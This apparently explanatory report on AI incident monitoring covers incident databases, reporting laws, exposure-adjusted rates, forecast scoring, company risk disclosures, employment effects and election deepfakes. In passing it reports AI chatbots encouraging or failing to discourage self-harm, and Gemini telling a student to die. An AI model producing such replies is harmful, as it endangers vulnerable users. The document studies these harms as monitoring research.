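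| Omitted disabilities in the monthly sample | Four or more | Caseworkers read every full file until staff find the cause |
| Successful appeals involving an omitted fact | Two in a month | Check other summaries from the same model version |
| Claimant who loses income because of a summary | One | Restore the payment and tell the head of claims the same day |

The last trigger does not wait for a statistical pattern, because the harm is serious enough for one case to justify action.

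### Public databases of AI incidents

Organisations can also learn from incidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. AIAAIC also relies on people to find and review cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles. The monitor therefore collects far more material, including more duplicates.

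A search for AI incidents can give very different results depending on the database. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They linked most harms to misuse, poor governance or the setting where people used the system, and fewer to defects in the model. They call this finding provisional because two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong.

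All three databases depend heavily on the press. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. For example, reporters covered the case of a student near Baltimore whom police handcuffed after a weapons detector at a school mistook his bag of chips for a gun, but a hiring tool that scores thousands of people slightly lower than they deserve may never make the news.

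The databases also provide weak evidence of whether a fix worked. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the three databases and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They used one news article per entry and caution that a reported response may be only an announcement. If a company promises new safeguards in the week of a scandal, an article from that week will not show whether it built them.

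### Duties to report serious incidents

The law requires few organisations to report AI incidents. Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must tell national authorities about serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppliers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for the most widespread cases. Organisations that use the systems have reporting duties too. Because of the delay described earlier, these duties will have little effect on hiring and benefits tools before December 2027.

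Since August 2025, the EU has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to its AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine these reports with those sent to national authorities, or to publish them.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so neither would require a benefits office to report that its software had caused claimants to lose their income.

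Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026. Some industries have their own rules that also cover AI, such as the US requirement to report certain crashes involving automated driving. For most other uses, the public record will continue to depend on journalists, lawsuits and voluntary disclosure.

### Why incident counts need exposure

A rising number of incidents can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that reporters have become more interested. Suppose a database lists 100 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in one year and 200 the next, while relevant conversations grow from 10 million to 50 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per million conversations.

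Changes in reporting can alter that conclusion. If the press covered 5% of cases in the first year and 10% in the second, the true number of cases stayed at 2,000 and the rate fell by 80%. If coverage instead dropped from 10% to 4%, the true number rose from 1,000 to 5,000 and the rate did not change.

Mengesha and colleagues propose first writing a question that specifies the people or conversations at risk, what exposes them to harm, the event to count and the period. Their main example concerns US conversations in which someone sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

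Incident databases could not be used to determine how much cases increased from 2024 to 2025. Depending on the source and the method, the increase was threefold, sixfold or many thousandfold. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users or chatbots, and a language model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

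The researchers therefore made an estimate from company data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired replies to estimate about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

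| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

On these estimates, a smaller share of chatbot conversations were harmful, but the total number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", and rightly warn that the total harm can still be large and growing. A developer might emphasise the falling rate, but a health service planning for the number of people who need help should look at the total.

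The improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by OpenAI's percentages, so the fall in the rate comes entirely from those percentages. OpenAI measured them on especially challenging conversations, which are likely to produce more bad replies than ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behaved like ChatGPT. With rough allowances for error, their method gives a 59% chance that the pattern is "mitigating", a 10% chance that harm per conversation is rising along with use, and a 32% chance that the data are too uncertain to tell.

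For deliberate attacks, even this much is often impossible. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how often they try, and failed attempts usually leave no public record. An organisation monitoring its own system has an advantage over outside researchers because it can count every use. The benefits office knows how many files its software has summarised, so it can report three omissions as three in 32,000 files, as long as it also reports how many of those files anyone checked.

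## Comparing predicted harms with the harms that occurred

An organisation that saved its forecasts before launch and kept records afterwards can compare the two. Few organisations have published such comparisons, though OpenAI has done so for its forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Researchers have instead compared large collections of warnings, such as the risks that companies describe to investors, with public records of AI incidents.

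### How to score a set of predictions

Suppose the benefits office named five harms before launching its summarising software and gave the probability that each would happen at least once in the first year. The harms and figures are invented.

| Harm | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant loses a payment because a summary left out a disability | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
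| A letter goes to the wrong person | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A summary mixes up two claimants | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A letter accuses an honest claimant of fraud | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A summary reveals a carer's medical history | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The software also went offline for a week and delayed payments, which nobody had predicted. The office had therefore named two of the three types of harm that occurred, so its coverage was 67%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of named harms that did not occur, was 60%. A longer list would probably have raised both figures.

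Neither figure takes account of the probabilities. The Brier score does:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives every harm a 50% chance scores 0.25. The office's five squared errors add up to 0.94, so its score is 0.19. That score leaves out a sixth harm, which occurred but which the office never named. Counting it as a forecast of 0% adds an error of 1 and raises the average to 0.32, which is worse than giving all six harms a 50% chance.

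Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. If a harm's true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Suppose two assessors each forecast the same 100 harms, and 20 occur. One gives every harm a 20% chance. The other gives 25 harms a 68% chance, and 17 of them occur, and gives the remaining 75 a 4% chance, and three of them occur. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has helped the office decide where to look. The second also has the better Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.16 (lower is better). Neither calibration nor the Brier score measures severity, so an office should score forecasts of serious harms separately.

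### Why incident databases rarely reveal false alarms

Researchers who start from a database of incidents can calculate coverage, the share of those incidents that somebody had warned of. They usually can't calculate a false-alarm rate, because the database leaves out systems that caused no reported harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, and the developers of 800 of them warned of bias. A database lists 40 tools that discriminated, 30 of which came with a warning. Coverage is 75%, but calculating the false-alarm rate requires knowing whether the other 770 tools with warnings treated applicants fairly or discriminated without anyone noticing.

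The 75% is also weak evidence that the warnings were useful, because 80% of all the tools came with one. The tools in the database were slightly less likely than average to have a warning, so in this example a warning would not have helped an employer avoid the tools that ended up in the news.

### Risks in model cards and harms in the news

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers name with recorded incidents. In July 2024, they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. As in the RiskRAG study described earlier, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the website's template in place. About 2% of all the cards (9,668) described any risk in substance.

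Those cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, including repeats. Rao and colleagues compared them with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The table gives each category's share of each collection.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
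| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other warnings concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These categories made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the developers were warning about harms that do occur. Their largest omission was deliberate misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A developer of a video model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is relevant to such a fraud but doesn't identify a crime or a victim.

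Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That is plausible, since a developer can test a model for errors without knowing who will use it. Developers could still ask what a criminal would do with realistic faces, and the tools described earlier for finding harms can help them.

The comparison shows what each group emphasised, not how well it predicted harms. The researchers did not follow individual models to see whether the risks on their cards came true, and many incidents happened before developers wrote the cards. The researchers also counted repeated warnings, so a card that many developers copied strongly affected the developers' percentages. Because each column adds up to 100%, a developer who writes more about bias lowers the share for fraud, even without writing any less about fraud.

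Some of the differences could also come from sorting errors. The language model that assigned the categories agreed with human labels 83% of the time in one check, and many of its disagreements involved misuse or misinformation. The misinformation gap (10% versus 13%) is therefore not very informative, but the malicious use gap (4% versus 22%) is probably too large to explain this way.

Researchers' attention to social and economic harm may be warranted, because databases built from news reports miss many slow or widely spread harms.

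### Matching incidents to company filings

A better test would match each incident to a dated warning from the company responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) does this using filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements.

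The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases described earlier and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, the main model's classifications closely matched a human's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check an annual report that a company involved had filed before the incident and another periodic report it filed afterwards.

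Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content from AI. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned of that type of harm and did not mention it in its next report.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
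|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Coverage counts only warnings that came before the harm, so it was 44.8%. It was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 1% for harms to social systems, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. These figures rise to 67% and 2% when they include risks that companies disclosed only afterwards.

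To check whether the gap merely reflected which companies were involved, the researchers randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. After swapping, coverage was 54% for system failures and 29% for social harms, so the mix of companies does not explain why there were almost no warnings about social harms. Swapping leaves overall coverage about the same, so this test can't show whether the overall 44.8% is better than chance.

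The results also depend on how closely a warning has to match an incident. The researchers repeated the comparison, first using seven broad groups of risk and then counting a warning about any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Social harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same group, out of seven | 42% | 33% | 58% |
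| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The claim that companies almost never disclose social harms depends heavily on sorting harms into 24 types. With seven broader groups, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a prediction that search changes could damage the news media. That is too generous, so the narrower types are fairer. But even under the loosest test, a quarter of incidents have no match, because the companies involved had disclosed no AI harm at all.

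### How much foresight the filings contain

Even with 24 types, a vague sentence can score as well as a precise one. Microsoft warned in January 2023 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as disclosing the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave. Tesla's filings described crashes involving its cars far more specifically.

To see how common vague matches were, Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models examine 94 incidents for which companies had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. Each model judged that the earlier warning described the right kind of harm in 89 cases, but only 46 or 51 of the warnings, depending on the model, described it for the same kind of system or use. If the sample is typical, specific warnings preceded between a fifth and a quarter of all 1,901 incidents, about half the headline coverage rate.

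Coverage rose from 28% of incidents before 2023 to 57% from 2023 onwards. Companies were probably responding more to general concern about AI than to evidence about their own products, although they may also have become better at foreseeing harm. They began disclosing new types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% of these additions came within a year after a similar incident involving the same company.

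In research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began disclosing such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. The same could happen with AI disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues' own study doesn't count warnings that were followed by no incident, so a company could list all 24 types of AI risk without penalty.

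A company may foresee a harm without disclosing it. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, but it may have foreseen many of the others and decided they were too small to matter to its investors. Internal impact assessments might show much better or much worse foresight, but outsiders usually can't read them.

The sample also leaves out most recorded incidents. In 6,771 of the 9,001, no company that files with the SEC had provided or used the system. OpenAI, which was not in the sample, had more recorded incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because reports of scams often name no company. The study therefore provides little evidence about malicious use, where Rao and colleagues found developers' largest omission. Like their study, it also depends on what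 journalists chose to report.

Dates are another source of error. For 865 of the matched incidents, the researchers did not know when the harm began and used the date in the database instead. Where they knew both dates, the database date was typically 117 days later, so a few apparent predictions may have been written after the harm had started. Among incidents with a known start date, coverage was about 42%.

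These problems make 44.8% a poor estimate of how well companies predict harm. The figure is better evidence of which harms they tell investors about. A regulator that wants warnings about harm to the public would have to ask companies for them directly.

### Exposure to language models and employment

Some predictions concern effects on a whole society, for which no single company keeps the records. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how far language models could affect US jobs. People and GPT-4 rated work tasks by whether a model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. The researchers then calculated an exposure score for each occupation:

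exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of tasks that a language model could speed up by itself, and E2 is the share that would also need software that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are in E1, six in E2 and two in neither. Its exposure is 50%, because E2 tasks count half. It would be 20% if they were left out and 80% if they counted in full.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of 19%. The 19% figure fell to 3% when they counted only what language models could already do by themselves, and rose to as much as 49% when they counted future software in full. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) rated the tasks again with seven newer models and found that the largest difference from the 2023 scores came from the choice of how to count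 future software, a choice it says "no data can settle".

The 2023 study scored occupations by their exposure to AI, but it did not forecast job losses or give a timetable. A high score could mean that AI would help workers or replace them. Other researchers used the scores to test whether employment has since fallen in the more exposed occupations.

There has been no general collapse in employment so far. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations in the US was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment at the firms in those records grew by about 6% between the launch and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

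Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

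### Whether AI caused the gap

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models are the main cause. Using unemployment insurance records up to October 2025, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for those, the period after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. They also suggest that technology firms were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, and that a 2022 tax change made software developers more expensive to employ.

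Unemployment insurance records can miss the effect that the payroll study found, because graduates who haven't yet been hired often can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT's launch, people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start jobs highly exposed to AI. Some of their other results fit the AI explanation better. For example, the pay premium associated with more exposed jobs shrank by roughly 70% after the launch.

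The payroll researchers replied to the argument about interest rates in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, arguing that rates were not a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. By August they had more evidence, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before ChatGPT. They do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

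Evidence from other data is mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't rule out the payroll finding, since graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI may take other work. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study by Dominski and Lee that found lower employment and higher unemployment in exposed occupations by early 2025. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

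The exposure scores therefore seem to have predicted which occupations would become harder for young people to get hired in, though not necessarily because of AI. More dramatic forecasts have not come true yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Fairlie and Wu, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Amodei's warning may still prove right, since AI is improving quickly and firms take time to adopt it.

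Better data on which firms use AI, and for what, would help identify the cause. But simply comparing firms that adopt AI early with other firms would not be enough, because the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect hiring.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Forecasts about elections were harder to score because they seldom specified a measurable effect. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It warned that AI had made false content easier to produce and that such content could disrupt the many elections due in that period. The ranking came from a survey of experts about severity and gave no probability that false content would change an election result.

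AI fakes did appear. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Rao and colleagues describe a fake video of a US congressman endorsing military support for a Taiwanese political party.

Researchers found fewer influential AI fakes in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell (2024) counted 16 viral cases during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections, and found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

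*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

Deepfakes appeared in election campaigns, as predicted, but there is little evidence from 2024 that they decided elections. This does not prove that they had no effect. Counts of viral posts miss private messages, and Meta's figure includes only what fact-checkers reviewed. To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to know how people who saw a fake would otherwise have voted. A fake can also humiliate a candidate or make voters doubt genuine recordings without changing who wins.

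Precautions may also have prevented some of the harm. In February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content about elections. Nobody can say how many fakes the agreement stopped, because the companies had not published a forecast of how many they expected without it.
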